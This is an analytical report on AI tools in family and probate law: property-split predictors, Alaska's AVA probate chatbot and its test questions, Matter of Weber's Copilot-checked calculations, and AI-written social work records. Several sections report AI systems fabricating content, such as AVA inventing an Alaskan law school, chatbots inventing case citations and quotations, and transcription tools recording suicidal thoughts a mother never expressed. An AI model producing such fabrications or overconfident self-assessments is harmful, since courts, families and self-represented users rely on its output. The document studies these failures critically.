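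Both partners must agree to any split, and the amount of outside review then depends on what they do with the agreement. Law Handbook SA's *amica* explains that the service can prepare either a non-binding written agreement or an application for consent orders, which asks a court to formalise the deal. The court can then question an unfair split. A couple who choose the non-binding agreement may be the only people who check it, and a partner who has never seen a lawyer may not know that 40% is low for someone in her position.

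The questionnaire is also a limited safeguard because it relies on people to describe their own relationship, and somebody who is afraid of a partner may not answer openly. The University of Newcastle's *Using artificial intelligence to help sort out divorce* (2022) recognises that such tools are convenient and can reduce distress, but warns against relying on them too much.

There is also a version for one person, amicaone. The Legal Services Commission of South Australia says it estimates a percentage split without involving the former partner. That can help someone decide whether they can afford to leave. But the estimate rests on one side's account of the assets and contributions, and it may become an anchor. A husband who has seen "60%" on a government-backed website may treat any lower offer as a loss, even if he left out half of what his wife contributed.

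### Are past decisions a fair guide?

Split Up's builders measured its accuracy by how closely it matched judges' past decisions. If those judges undervalued housework, a perfectly accurate prediction would undervalue it too. The builders also removed cases that experts considered mistaken. That may have kept some bad decisions out of the training data, but it made the judges look more consistent than they were and let the experts decide what counted as correct.

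Past cases also go out of date. Most of Split Up's cases came from Melbourne and dated from 1993. Zeleznikow and Stranieri warned that attitudes to spouses' contributions might have changed since then, and that judges in other states were more conservative. The law has changed too. Justice Family Lawyers, an Australian law firm, says the Family Law Act has set out a four-step approach to dividing property since 10 June 2025. A tool trained on earlier judgments would need testing against the amended Act.

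Court judgments and couples' agreements both have drawbacks as training data. Zeleznikow and Stranieri estimated that only about 1,000 of Australia's 100,000 divorces a year ended in a judgment, so judgments mostly show how courts treat couples who couldn't settle. iTnews' *Fed Court turns to AI to predict asset split after relationship breakdown* describes a 2019 Federal Court of Australia prototype that learned from agreements instead, using 1,600 applications for consent orders. These are closer to ordinary separations, but some people will have accepted a poor deal because they were tired or short of money. A tool that learns from their agreements could present the same poor deal to others as normal. The prototype was not yet in use, and Jessica Der Matossian, the court's digital practice registrar, said it could only make recommendations because AI wasn't transparent enough to make decisions.

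Zeleznikow replies that such software makes decisions more consistent, shows the public how courts decide, and helps people settle because they know what they would probably get at trial. The case for consistency is strong, since a wife's share shouldn't depend on which judge hears her case. Knowing the likely result also matters to the many people who have no lawyer. In *Intelligent Legal Tech to Empower Self-Represented Litigants*, Schmitz and Zeleznikow (2021) cite a figure of 72% for the share of American family cases in which at least one side has no lawyer.

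But consistent results aren't necessarily fair. Suppose that, on the same facts, half the judges would give the wife 55% and the other half 65%. A tool that suggests 60% to everyone treats all these couples alike, though none of the judges would give 60%. It may also ignore relevant differences between couples, such as an illness the questionnaire doesn't ask about.

Prediction is easier to defend when a tool is presented only as estimating what a court would probably do, because researchers can test that estimate against later judgments. If similar cases ended at either 55% or 65%, reporting both figures is also more honest than reporting only 60%, because it shows a couple that outcomes differ and what they are negotiating over.

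## Alaska's probate chatbot

Alaska's state courts have built the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), a chatbot that answers the public's questions about probate, such as which forms to file after a parent's death. It is for people who haven't yet reached a judge. Court staff can test AVA in advance and study its answers later, but no official reads an answer before the user does, so only the user can check it before acting on it.

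Stacey Marz, the courts' administrative director, wanted a low-cost version of the state's family law helpline, where court employees give free guidance. The National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that advises American courts, provided the first grant. Tom Martin, a lawyer who founded the legal AI company LawDroid, developed the software. The project was supposed to take three months, according to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026). In February 2025, *Chatbots for justice* (Runyon, 2025) described the chatbot, AVA, as in its final testing phase. Court Leader’s Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers, dates the release to January 2026, about eleven months later.

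### How AVA produces an answer

AVA uses retrieval-augmented generation and is supposed to draw only on the court's probate self-help pages. The court's legal team turned these pages into question-and-answer pairs and vetted them, according to Cyberjustice's *AI as a Gateway to Justice*, a Canadian summary of a webinar with the developers. For each question, the software searches this collection, and a language model writes a plain-language reply with links to the court pages it draws on. In early 2025, the team was still comparing models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

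Beagle+, a legal chatbot run by the People's Law School in British Columbia, uses software that scans legal websites every night and updates its material automatically, according to Cyberjustice. In Alaska, a person has approved each entry, but staff have to notice when a form or rule changes and correct the entry themselves. Otherwise AVA could accurately repeat an outdated instruction.

Early versions of AVA also expressed too much sympathy. Testers complained that everybody in their lives was already offering condolences, so the team removed AVA's. Ordinary users could spot that problem, but they couldn't be expected to notice a mistake about probate law.

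### The law school that doesn't exist

When the team asked AVA where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of a law school in Alaska, although the state has no law school. Aubrie Souza, a consultant at the National Center for State Courts, told NBC News that the team had trouble with hallucinations "regardless of the model", even though AVA was supposed to use only its collection.

A model given retrieved documents can still draw on what it learned in training. If the documents don't contain a good answer, the model can fill the gap with something that is usually true elsewhere, and in most American states a local law school is a sensible place to look for legal help. The instruction to use only the supplied documents is part of the text the model processes, so it makes outside material less likely but doesn't block it. This probably explains the law school answer, but NBC News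 doesn't report which entries AVA had retrieved, so the explanation is unconfirmed.

A model can also make mistakes when it uses only approved material. Cyberjustice reports that AVA inferred incorrect legal principles during testing. For example, if a court page describes a short procedure for transferring a dead person's car and bank account, the model might conclude that the same procedure works for her house, even though that isn't on the page. In consumer law, Beagle+ similarly reinforced the common but false belief that private car sales are always final.

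The search can also return an entry about the wrong kind of probate case. The model may then summarise that entry perfectly and still mislead the user. This mistake is harder to catch than the law school error, because the linked page will match the answer.

The court could prevent invented text by having AVA display only answers that staff had written in advance, but the software might still pick the wrong answer, and it would have none to give when a question didn't match any of them. A less drastic option, which Runyon describes in a follow-up article, is to have software compare each reply with the source documents and flag unsupported statements. That should catch an invented law school, but it would do little to catch a correct summary of the wrong page.

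### The test questions

The team put 91 questions to AVA, recorded the replies and judged how accurate and clear they were. LawDroid then used the results to improve the answers. After several rounds the team switched to 16 questions, because running and marking all 91 took too long. If a lawyer needs ten minutes to check each reply, a round of 91 takes about 15 hours and a round of 16 takes less than three. Martin told NBC News that 20 queries cost about 11 cents under one setup. At that rate all 91 would cost about 50 cents, so computing costs can't have been the obstacle.

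The published lists don't quite match these numbers. The long version of Court Leader's *AVA Test Questions* (2026) stops at number 89. The short version has 16 questions, the same number NBC News reported, although the podcast's own page says 15.

Many questions on the long list are clearly Alaskan. They cover who inherits shares in Alaska Native corporations, whether an estate can lease out a fishing permit, and what to do about relatives who are taking things from a house in Ekuk while the person responsible for the estate lives in Anchorage. At least two questions appear twice word for word, so the list covers fewer than 89 separate points. Several others are rewordings, which are useful because users won't all phrase a question the same way.

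The long list also includes messages a probate chatbot shouldn't treat as probate questions, such as "Can you represent me?" and "My husband hits me." It should direct the second user to protection and emergency help. These entries are among the most valuable on the list because people under stress may not know or care which topics a chatbot covers.

None of them is on the short list. Jeannie Sato, the courts' director of access to justice services, said the team chose some questions that AVA had previously got wrong, some complicated ones and some basic ones that it expected to be common. That is a reasonable way to check whether old faults have returned, but "Where do I get legal help?" isn't on either published list. A tester using only these lists might not notice if AVA started mentioning the law school again, unless another question prompted the same advice.

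Marking the answers also takes judgment. The short list includes the question "I'm the personal representative. What do I have to do?" A personal representative is the person the court has put in charge of an estate. A reply could describe every duty correctly but leave out a deadline. A court that counts that reply as right will report higher accuracy than one that counts it as wrong, even if the answers are the same. NBC News gives no score for either list.

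### What a perfect score would prove

Suppose AVA had answered all 16 questions correctly, and suppose the court had drawn them at random from everything the public asks. If AVA's true error rate is *p*, the chance of getting *n* random questions right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still compatible with a perfect score at 95% confidence, set that chance equal to 5% and solve for *p*:

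*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the chatbot answers all 16 questions correctly, the upper limit on its error rate is about 17%, meaning that a chatbot that gets one answer in six wrong would still pass the test about one time in 20. One wrong answer out of 16 raises the limit to about 26%. With 91 questions and no mistakes, the limit is about 3%. To bring it down to 1%, the court would need 299 questions and no mistakes.

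The same formula shows how often a faulty chatbot would get a perfect score:

| True error rate | All 16 correct | All 91 correct | All 300 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 40% | 5% |
| 5% | 44% | 0.9% | almost never |
| 10% | 19% | less than 0.01% | almost never |
| 17% | 5% | almost never | almost never |

A chatbot that misleads one user in 20 would pass the 16-question test nearly half the time. Marz told NBC News that the project needed to be "100% accurate". No finite test of this kind can establish that, and 16 questions provide only weak evidence of it.

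These figures only illustrate the problem, because AVA's test questions weren't a random sample. The team deliberately included hard questions and questions it had failed before, which would make AVA look worse than it is in ordinary use. But LawDroid had spent months improving the answers to the test questions, so AVA would also look better than it is on new ones. The lists don't show which effect is larger. The usual solution is to keep a second set of questions only for measuring performance and never show it to the developer.

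Repeating the same 16 questions wouldn't solve this either. Asking each one five times would give 80 answers, but they would cover the same 16 points and wouldn't show whether the chatbot answers questions about fishing permits correctly. Repetition is still worthwhile because a language model can answer the same question differently on different days, and Runyon lists inconsistent responses among the faults the team had to fix.

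### A smaller job for AVA

Marz had hoped that AVA could do the work of the court's human facilitators. By the launch, she was "not confident that the bots can work in that fashion", because some answers were inaccurate or incomplete. She thought better models might change this.

Facilitators are hard to replace partly because they can ask about things the caller hasn't mentioned. Someone who wants to sell her dead mother's house may not realise that it matters whether her mother owned it jointly. The developers designed AVA to ask follow-up questions too. In an example in Cyberjustice, a user asks whether she needs to go to court, and AVA asks about the type of probate and the value of the estate. Such questions help only if they cover the fact that matters in the user's case.

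The Alaska Court System now describes a more limited service in its *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. It says AVA can explain procedures and suggest forms but can't give legal advice, tell people what to do in their case or review their documents. It also warns that AVA may make mistakes and tells users to check every answer against the linked pages.

That check would probably expose the law school, since no court page mentions one. It works less well when the link leads to the wrong page or the answer leaves out a step that appears on a page AVA didn't link to, and it only helps if people do it. Angela Tripp of the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, warned in a webinar that people rely too much on AI tools because the tools sound clear and confident (Butler, 2026, *When courts meet GenAI*). The court may add to this problem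 by stating flatly that AVA draws only on the court's web pages. AVA was meant to work that way from the start, but it still made up a law school during testing.

Without AVA, some of these users would ask a general chatbot, which may confuse Alaska's rules with another state's and give them no court page to check. AVA could therefore be an improvement even if it is sometimes wrong. Nobody has published a comparison of AVA with a general chatbot, or of either one with reading the court's website unaided.

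### After the launch

The court doesn't control the language models it uses. Companies replace and retire them, and Martin expects to make regular checks and to update the prompts or the models when that happens. A new model may follow the instruction to stick to the documents more or less strictly than the old one. Beagle+'s developers report that its accuracy rose from 70% to 90% when they moved from GPT-3.5 to a version of GPT-4, and then to 99% after they improved the retrieval and added filters and legal review. That upgrade improved accuracy, but if changing the model can move accuracy by 20 points, a court shouldn't assume that last year's test still applies.

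The short list is quick enough to run after every update, but it would often miss new errors. If an update caused AVA to fail on 5% of the questions it used to answer correctly, 16 random questions would miss the problem 44% of the time. It would make sense to run the full list whenever the model changes and the short one after smaller adjustments. The team would also need to retest when the court revises its forms, even if the model stays the same.

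The court's FAQ contains no figures on how many people have used AVA or how often it has been wrong. The court keeps transcripts and says it may work with outside organisations to audit them and publish a report, but no such report seems to have appeared yet. Staff could fix the biggest weakness of the test lists by using the transcripts to draw a random sample of what people really asked. They could also add checks on conversations about debts, disputed wills or violence, where a wrong answer could do the most harm.

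An audit would help future users more than past ones. To protect privacy, the court tells users not to enter their names or addresses. If a lawyer reading the transcripts finds that AVA told someone to pay the wrong creditor first, the court will probably be unable to contact that person.

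## A chatbot calculation offered as evidence in a New York trust case

AVA's users can check an answer only against the linked pages. When someone offers a chatbot's output as evidence in a contested case, though, the other side's lawyer can question it, and a judge decides whether to rely on it. *Matter of Weber* (Schopf, 2024) records one such review. Jonathan Schopf is the judge of the Surrogate's Court, New York's probate court, in Saratoga County.

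### The house on Cat Island

Michael Weber died in 2003. He left property in trust for his son Owen and named his sister Susan as trustee. The trust received a house on Cat Island in the Bahamas, which made up about 16% of its assets. Susan Weber rented the house out and visited about once a year, partly on holiday and at the trust's expense. She sold it in January 2022 for $485,000. Owen Weber argued that she should have sold it much earlier and invested the money.

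His expert, Charles Ranson, put a figure on the loss. He assumed that a sale in 2004 would have left $250,000 after costs, and estimated what that sum would have become in the Vanguard Balanced Index Fund. The formula is ordinary compound growth, where *n* is the number of years:

final value = starting sum × (1 + yearly return)ⁿ

The trust's loss would be the final value minus what it actually gained from keeping and selling the house.

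Ranson testified that he had used Microsoft Copilot to cross-check his calculations, the reverse of the usual arrangement, in which a person checks the software's output. He couldn't recall his prompt, name Copilot's sources or explain how it reached an answer, so nobody could tell whether it had checked his figure independently or just repeated numbers he had typed in.

### Why the claim failed anyway

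Owen Weber had to prove that his aunt had breached her duty as trustee and that the trust lost money as a result. He also had to prove when she should have sold the house. Ranson, who testified for Weber, had no expertise in property and had looked at no data on the Cat Island market. He also weakened Weber's case by testifying that a trustee visiting the property could spend about half the trip on holiday. Schopf doubted the trustee's account of her visits but found no proof of a breach.

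That made the damages irrelevant, but he went through Ranson's figures anyway and found them unreliable. Ranson calculated growth from 31 December 2004, although the trust didn't take over the house until January 2008. He had watched the whole hearing by video link, including the evidence about that date, and still used 2004. His reports left out property taxes for several years, as well as taxes and fees on the hypothetical investment. Ranson admitted that the standard method required reviewing about 216 investment statements, and that he had skipped it because it was too costly.

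Only then did Schopf turn to AI. Owen Weber would have lost even if Ranson had never opened Copilot.

### Three computers, three answers

On a court computer, Schopf asked Copilot what $250,000 invested in the fund from 31 December 2004 to 31 January 2021 would be worth. Copilot answered $949,070.97, which differed from Ranson's figure. On two other court computers, it gave $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000. Schopf accepted that the differences weren't large, but thought that any variation cast doubt on Copilot's reliability.

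He has a point, because a calculator returns the same answer every time, and a figure given to the cent suggests a precision that Copilot didn't have. But the three answers differ by at most about $2,800, or 0.3%, and imply average returns of 8.64% to 8.66% a year. To find out whether any of them was right, Schopf would have needed to compare them with the fund's published returns, and his opinion doesn't mention doing so.

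Repeating the question was even less useful for catching the expert's main mistakes, because the question already contained Ranson's starting date and his $250,000. The date would still have been wrong if every computer had returned $949,070.97. The table gives estimates of how much each fault matters, using the average return implied by Copilot's first answer.

| Fault | Approximate effect on the result |
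|---|---|
| Copilot's three answers differ | $2,800 |
| The calculation ignores a fund charge of, say, 0.2% a year | $30,000 |
| Closing costs are $20,000 instead of $38,070 | up to $69,000 |
| Growth starts in December 2004 instead of January 2008 | $213,000 |
| The report leaves out the price the house really sold for | $485,000 |

These are rough figures. The estimate for the date assumes steady growth, for example, although markets crashed in 2008.

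Ranson's estimate of the closing costs may not have been far off. The trust paid $38,070 on a sale at $485,000, or 7.8% of the price. Ranson's $20,000 was about 7.4% of an assumed price of roughly $270,000. If costs rise in proportion to the price, he was nearly right, and Schopf's other criticism, that Ranson gave no basis for his estimate, is stronger.

### Asking Copilot whether it is reliable

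Schopf also asked Copilot whether it was accurate, whether it was reliable, and whether its calculations were reliable enough for court. Its answer about reliability began "You bet" and suggested consulting experts on critical issues. When asked about court, it said experts should verify its information before anyone used it there. Schopf concluded that Copilot's developers recognise the need for a trained person to supervise it.

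Copilot's answers about its reliability can't show much more than that. A language model answers such questions as it answers any other, by producing a likely reply. It doesn't consult a record of its past errors, so the warning would probably have been the same whether $949,070.97 was exactly right or badly wrong. A standard disclaimer doesn't measure confidence, though the headline of ABA Journal's *When queried by judge, chatbot had less faith in its output*, taken from a joke in Ars Technica, implies that it does. It would have been more useful to give Copilot fifty investment questions with known answers and count the errors.

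### Disclosure and the Frye hearing

Schopf ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they introduce it, and that the court should hold a Frye hearing before admitting it. Under the Frye test, named after a 1923 case, the method behind expert evidence must be generally accepted in its field. The judge decides the scope of the hearing.

Ranson insisted that people in his field generally accept using Copilot for expert reports, but he couldn't name a publication to support this. Schopf contrasted his testimony with *People v. Wakefield*, a criminal case in which New York's highest court accepted DNA-analysis software in 2022. Experts in that case had explained the mathematics at a full hearing and pointed to peer-reviewed studies.

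The Frye test suits software like that, which does one job and has a scientific literature, but it fits a general chatbot less well. Trust professionals might all adopt Copilot because it saves time, which wouldn't show that a particular calculation was correct. A party could also argue that the method is compound growth, which everybody accepts, and that Copilot only did the arithmetic. Casemine's *Marpe v. Tonoga, Inc* (2026) describes a December 2025 appeal ruling in a pollution case that limits Frye hearings where the experts' methods are already well established. The ruling would help a party making that argument.

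The scope of Schopf's rule is also unclear. He imposes the duty on evidence "generated by" AI, which he distinguishes from material that people prepare with its assistance. Ranson used Copilot only for a cross-check, so the rule may not cover the conduct that prompted it. Other courts could also treat the AI passage as a non-binding comment, because the claim had already failed.

Goldman, in *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, argues that the court needed no special rule for AI. An expert who uses a spreadsheet probably has to hand it over so that the other side can check the assumptions, and an expert who asks a chatbot for a valuation should likewise hand over the queries. This seems right about what the other side needs for a fair check. But a separate duty to disclose AI use would still help, since the other side may not think to ask for the queries if it doesn't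 know that the expert used a chatbot.

The same principle applies to a judge's arithmetic. In a footnote, Schopf calculates that the house made the trust a net profit of $174,077.76. That equals the $323,721.68 of sale proceeds that the trust reinvested minus an operating loss of $149,643.92. He doesn't deduct the house's value when the trust received it, so calling the whole sum a profit is questionable. The figure didn't decide the case, and readers can question it because the opinion gives both numbers.

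### Other experts who used AI

Federal courts apply Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence instead of the Frye test. The rule requires an expert's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. A court using it could have rejected Ranson's starting date without deciding anything about Copilot. The next four cases involve experts who used AI in civil disputes outside family and inheritance law.

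In January 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota threw out a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor, because it cited articles that AI had invented. The judge wrote that the fake sources shattered his credibility, according to Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief* (2025), but she didn't fault him for using AI in his research, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025). Three months later, a federal judge in New York allowed an expert in a product defect case to testify although he had used ChatGPT to confirm his opinions, a use close to Ranson's, according to Mealey's *Expert’s ChatGPT Usage Not Grounds To Exclude, Judge Says* (2025). The rulings suggest that an expert may consult a chatbot as long as he has a sound opinion of his own.

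Courts haven't settled whether the other side can see an expert's AI prompts. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) reports that a federal magistrate judge in Connecticut ordered one side in a case against Shell to hand over its expert's prompts, but the order is on hold while a more senior judge reviews it. In a Texas case over a factory explosion, an expert for the manufacturer 3M produced about 350 pages of ChatGPT history during his deposition, including a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". From a request like that, the other side can see how the expert approached the question, which a polished report would hide. Ranson couldn't recall his prompt, so Owen Weber's aunt had nothing comparable to examine.

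New York's highest court has since tightened the rules for recordings, in a case that began in family court with allegations of sexual abuse. The court excluded the recordings by four votes to three in February 2026, according to Pryor Cashman's *New York Court of Appeals Gives Lawyers Powerful Arguments*. In *New York’s Highest Court Grapples with Video Evidence*, Weber (2026), a lawyer who shares the trust family's surname, thinks the ruling has probably made video evidence harder to admit. The ruling was about how to prove that a recording is genuine, so it does not change Schopf's Frye requirement.

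### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert relies on AI. It is less clear what happens when a party offers AI output without an expert, such as a printout of a chatbot's estimate of a house's value. The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted Rule 707 to cover such cases and published it for comment in August 2025. The proposed rule would hold the output to the same standards as an expert's opinion.

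Commenters disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. One witness searched the case law and found no attempt to offer a generative AI's conclusions without an expert (U.S. Courts, *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet*, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association were among those who replied that it is already happening, especially in criminal cases (Furman, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2026).

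The committee revised the draft. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all "machine-generated" evidence and requires advance notice to the other side. It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system works, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances, such as convincing validation tests. Under the accompanying note, judges would ask whether anyone has tested the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps, and whether someone else can reproduce the output. Ranson's cross-check would have failed on the last two points.

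An expert can cost more than the dispute is worth. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports the concern that the rule would favour parties with money. That concern would be serious in family courts, where many people can't afford a lawyer. But a parent without a lawyer would also struggle to challenge a printout from the other side.

The rule is a long way from taking effect. On 7 May 2026 the committee decided to hear from technology experts before publishing the revised draft for comment. At the October meeting held for this purpose, the panellists struggled to distinguish AI-generated evidence from the ordinary use of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut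 As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026). Even if adopted, the rule will bind only federal courts, although many states model their evidence rules on the federal ones. It also wouldn't have applied to Ranson, who testified as an expert.

### Invented cases in two Australian estate disputes

Courts have paid more attention to invented citations than to AI use with no obvious defect, as Rivkin Radler's *Courts Beginning to Set Standards for Evidence Relying upon Artificial Intelligence* observes. Maddocks' *AI in Court* (2026) describes two examples of invented citations from the Australian state of Victoria. In one, *Re Walker*, a contested probate matter decided in November 2025, a solicitor used AI to draft submissions to the Supreme Court. The court couldn't find some of the cases he cited and asked him for details, and they turned out not to exist.

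In *Oberoi v Douglas*, decided in March 2026, the written case filed with the state's Court of Appeal cited non-existent cases and included invented quotations from real ones. The quotations are harder to catch because confirming that the case exists doesn't expose them; a reader has to search the judgment for the quoted words.

The court told lawyers not to use AI for court documents unless they verify the result "independently and thoroughly". *Re Walker* adds that they must understand the tools' limits and disclose their use. In that case the lawyer's own review had failed, leaving only the judge's check. Invented cases can get past a judge too, as in a Georgia divorce where they ended up in the court's own order.

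## AI-written social work records in the family courts of England and Wales

Judges can look up a cited case, but they depend on the social worker's record for what a mother said during a home visit. In England and Wales, a council that wants to take a child into care must prove that the child has suffered, or is likely to suffer, significant harm, usually because of the care at home. Lawyers call this test the threshold. Much of the evidence for it comes from notes that social workers made months earlier, and software increasingly writes the first draft of those notes.

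### How much AI text reaches the courts

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, found 85 local authorities using AI transcription tools in social care, according to CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That figure doesn't show how many social workers use the tools or how many of the resulting records reach court.

In a March 2026 lecture, *Improving children's lives*, Lisa Harker told family judges and lawyers that court documents "frequently contain AI-generated content" (Harker, 2026). Harker directs the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory, which researches the family courts. She named three sources of this content: social workers' transcription tools, lawyers' searches for case law, and people without lawyers who ask ChatGPT to write their submissions. She gave no figures, and nobody seems to have published a count.

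The Observatory also updated its briefing on AI in March. Family Law's *Nuffield Family Justice Observatory updates briefing on the role of AI* (2026) summarises three areas where AI might help: guiding families through the process, reducing administration, and helping professionals analyse information. The briefing also warns about bias, privacy and accuracy. Like the lecture, it is better evidence that the family courts take AI-written text seriously than of how much of it they receive.

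### From a home visit to the judge

In this invented example, a social worker visits a mother whose baby cries through the night.

| Stage | Wording | Who could still notice the error |
|---|---|---|
| Home visit | The worker asks about the crying. The mother answers, "Some nights I just want it all to stop." | No error yet |
| Transcript | "Some nights I just want it all to stop." The worker's question is missing because the baby was screaming. | The worker, or anyone who plays the recording |
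| AI summary | Mother disclosed suicidal thoughts. | The worker, if she remembers the conversation or checks the recording |
| Case file | Mother has experienced suicidal ideation. | The worker, or the mother if somebody shows her the entry |
| Report to the court | Mother's suicidal ideation puts the baby at risk of significant harm. | The mother, who can deny it but may have no way to prove it |

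The summary makes the serious mistake. Everyone who writes after that can copy the earlier document faithfully and still mislead the judge.

Noise, accents and people talking over each other can cause errors in a transcript. In one example from the Ada Lovelace research, which CARE quotes, a child was describing parents fighting and the software produced something about "fishfingers or flies or trees". Any reader would notice that error, but some tools now use a language model to fill gaps where the audio is poor or silent. Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE wrote on its website that this makes both plausible text and fabrication more likely, according to Legal Futures' *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*. When the software turns nonsense into a sensible sentence, the reader can no longer tell from the text that it misheard.

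A summary can mislead without containing a false statement. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* describes a study in which AI-generated summaries used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often for men than for women. The software more often left out women's similar needs or described them in milder terms. The effect may differ between models, and it is unclear which ones councils use. A social worker reading one summary at a time would struggle to spot this pattern, because each might seem reasonable.

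The social worker's edit is the best chance to catch an error, because she was at the visit. She has to check for what the software left out as well as what it got wrong, and nothing in the summary alerts her to an omission. Her memory also fades, and if she reads the summary a week later, she may start to remember the visit as the summary presents it.

Once the note is in the case file, managers and other social workers may rely on it without having met the family. Social Work England's *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work* raises the concern that AI can alter people's voices in case records. If a child says "Dad went mental" and the record reads "father became dysregulated", a later reader can't tell what the child saw or who chose the word "dysregulated". A worker may then ask another AI tool to draft the court report by summarising these notes,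 which are already summaries.

### What the Ada Lovelace researchers found

The institute's researchers, Oliver Bruff and Lara Groves, interviewed 39 social workers and senior staff at 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. The tools were mainly Beam's Magic Notes and Microsoft Copilot. The interviews ran from spring to autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises people on their rights to social care.

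Almost all the social workers said the tools helped them. They also accepted full responsibility for the output, but Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* reports that they differed significantly on how accurate it was and how much checking it needed. CASCAIDr says some spent an hour checking a record while others skimmed it in minutes, though both groups might honestly say they had reviewed it.

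The most serious example was a summary wrongly stating that someone had expressed suicidal thoughts. In a care case, a council could rely on such a statement to meet the legal threshold.

The study can't show how often this happens. Interviewees can describe only the errors that they or a colleague noticed, so the sample leaves out those that got past review. In *Transcribing trust*, the Ada Lovelace Institute planned to recruit from authorities already piloting the tools, which may also have brought in more enthusiasts than average. To measure accuracy, researchers would need to compare a random sample of finished records with the original audio.

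Councils haven't filled that gap. The institute called current approaches to evaluation and ethics "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. The institute, the Observatory and Sargeant's evidence review all receive money from the Nuffield Foundation, so more research from outside that group would be welcome.

### The Cornwall assessments

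In September 2026, the family court in Truro heard *Cornwall County Council v M*, a care case about three children. Their parents had subjected two of them and an older sibling to extensive physical abuse. The court had an independent social worker's assessments of the parents and wider family. According to The Transparency Project, judges usually give such an expert's conclusions considerably more weight than those of the council's own staff.

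The expert submitted five assessments, including updates. She didn't mention AI in the first one. When asked about it, she said that Copilot had helped her organise and draft the material but had done no analysis, and that she had reviewed and verified everything.

Two later reports contained Copilot's comments to the expert about its own drafting. One comment described a shorter version as "more likely to withstand cross-examination". In court, the expert said that Copilot had generated one entire report from her notes, but maintained that the opinions were hers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence* (2026) reports that the language was also very different from her own.

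Judge Flexman described a sliding scale from acceptable to unacceptable AI use. He had no significant concern about Copilot correcting grammar or transcribing conversations, but he thought that generating an entire report from notes could amount to AI authorship. He couldn't give the expert's evidence significant weight, both because of this concern and because the evidence lacked rigour and clarity. He also said that the rule requiring experts to account for other people's involvement in a report could cover AI.

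The expert's own review had failed at least twice, and her assurance about an earlier report had given no protection. The judge's check worked better, partly because Copilot's comments were still in the text. If the expert had deleted those few sentences, the lawyers would have had less reason to ask how she had written the reports. Her evidence in court might still have exposed the weak reasoning.

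The judge's view of transcription seems too relaxed. He called Copilot a closed, secure tool with no risk of publication, which addresses privacy but not the risk that the transcript is wrong. Reconstructing a mother's words from a noisy recording looks like clerical work, but unlike correcting a comma, it can change the evidence.

### AI used by parents, witnesses and a judge

Three other decisions show how far catching errors in AI text depends on being able to compare it with its source. In *D (A Child) (Recusal)* (2025), a mother without a lawyer gave the Court of Appeal a written argument generated by AI. It mixed real cases with invented ones and misapplied the law, according to Solicitors Journal's *Does AI Help Or Hinder Litigants-in-Person in the Family Court?*. Lord Justice Baker found it "entirely understandable" that she had turned to AI, but held that everyone, with or without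 a lawyer, must make sure the cases they cite exist and support their argument. The court could identify the invented cases by searching for them.

In *M v F* (2026), a witness used AI to help prepare a statement. Lawyers questioned the witness at length, but the judge still wasn't clear how the tool had been used. This account comes from *AI in the family courts*, by a family lawyer writing as julia507, who relied on another lawyer's commentary and advises caution until the full judgment is available. If this account is right, the judge could not show that the statement was false or tell which words were the witness's own.

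In *Re B* (2026), a case about an eight-month-old baby with a fractured skull whose parents had learning difficulties, the judge used AI herself. Judge Hesford turned her findings into plain bullet points with a secure judicial tool built on Copilot, and all the advocates found the summaries very useful. The summaries were easy to review because the judge knew what she had decided and the lawyers could compare them with the full judgment.

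### Why the judge is badly placed

Social workers and Copilot both write statements in the professional third person. A judge therefore can't tell from the wording whether a sentence such as "Mother appeared tired and became tearful when discussing her partner" comes from the social worker's memory or is a detail Copilot generated because it was likely at that point in the text.

The social worker would normally be questioned in court. But if she has made dozens of visits since the conversation, she may not notice that the AI recorded it wrongly, especially if she never checked the note at the time. She may read the note to refresh her memory and then sincerely repeat its mistake. Questioning can expose someone who doesn't know her case, as it did in Cornwall, but it is less likely to expose a mistake that the witness believes is true.

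If the mother denies making the remark, the recording would be the best way to settle the dispute, but Lefley says these tools delete recordings within 30 days as standard. The judge would then have to weigh the denial of a parent with an obvious reason to make it against a dated professional record, and might well prefer the record.

Deleting recordings can hurt the council too. A parent who did threaten to harm a child can blame the software, knowing that no recording exists to prove otherwise. Lefley calls this the liar's dividend. If the court then doubts an accurate note, the child could stay in danger.

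Social workers made mistakes before they had AI, and handwritten notes don't come with a recording either. A tired worker's shorthand might be less accurate than an AI transcript. But her notes contain what she noticed and thought important, so a lawyer can ask her why she wrote them. She can't explain why the software chose a word, or vouch for it if she didn't check it.

### What the safeguards would cost

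JUSTICE wants judges, social workers, families and regulators to agree on standards for family cases, including how to preserve the audio. The police and the Crown Prosecution Service already stress the importance of keeping original recordings when AI transcribes material for criminal cases. Storage should be cheap, since an hour of speech takes up roughly 30 megabytes at ordinary quality and a phone could hold recordings of 1,000 hour-long visits.

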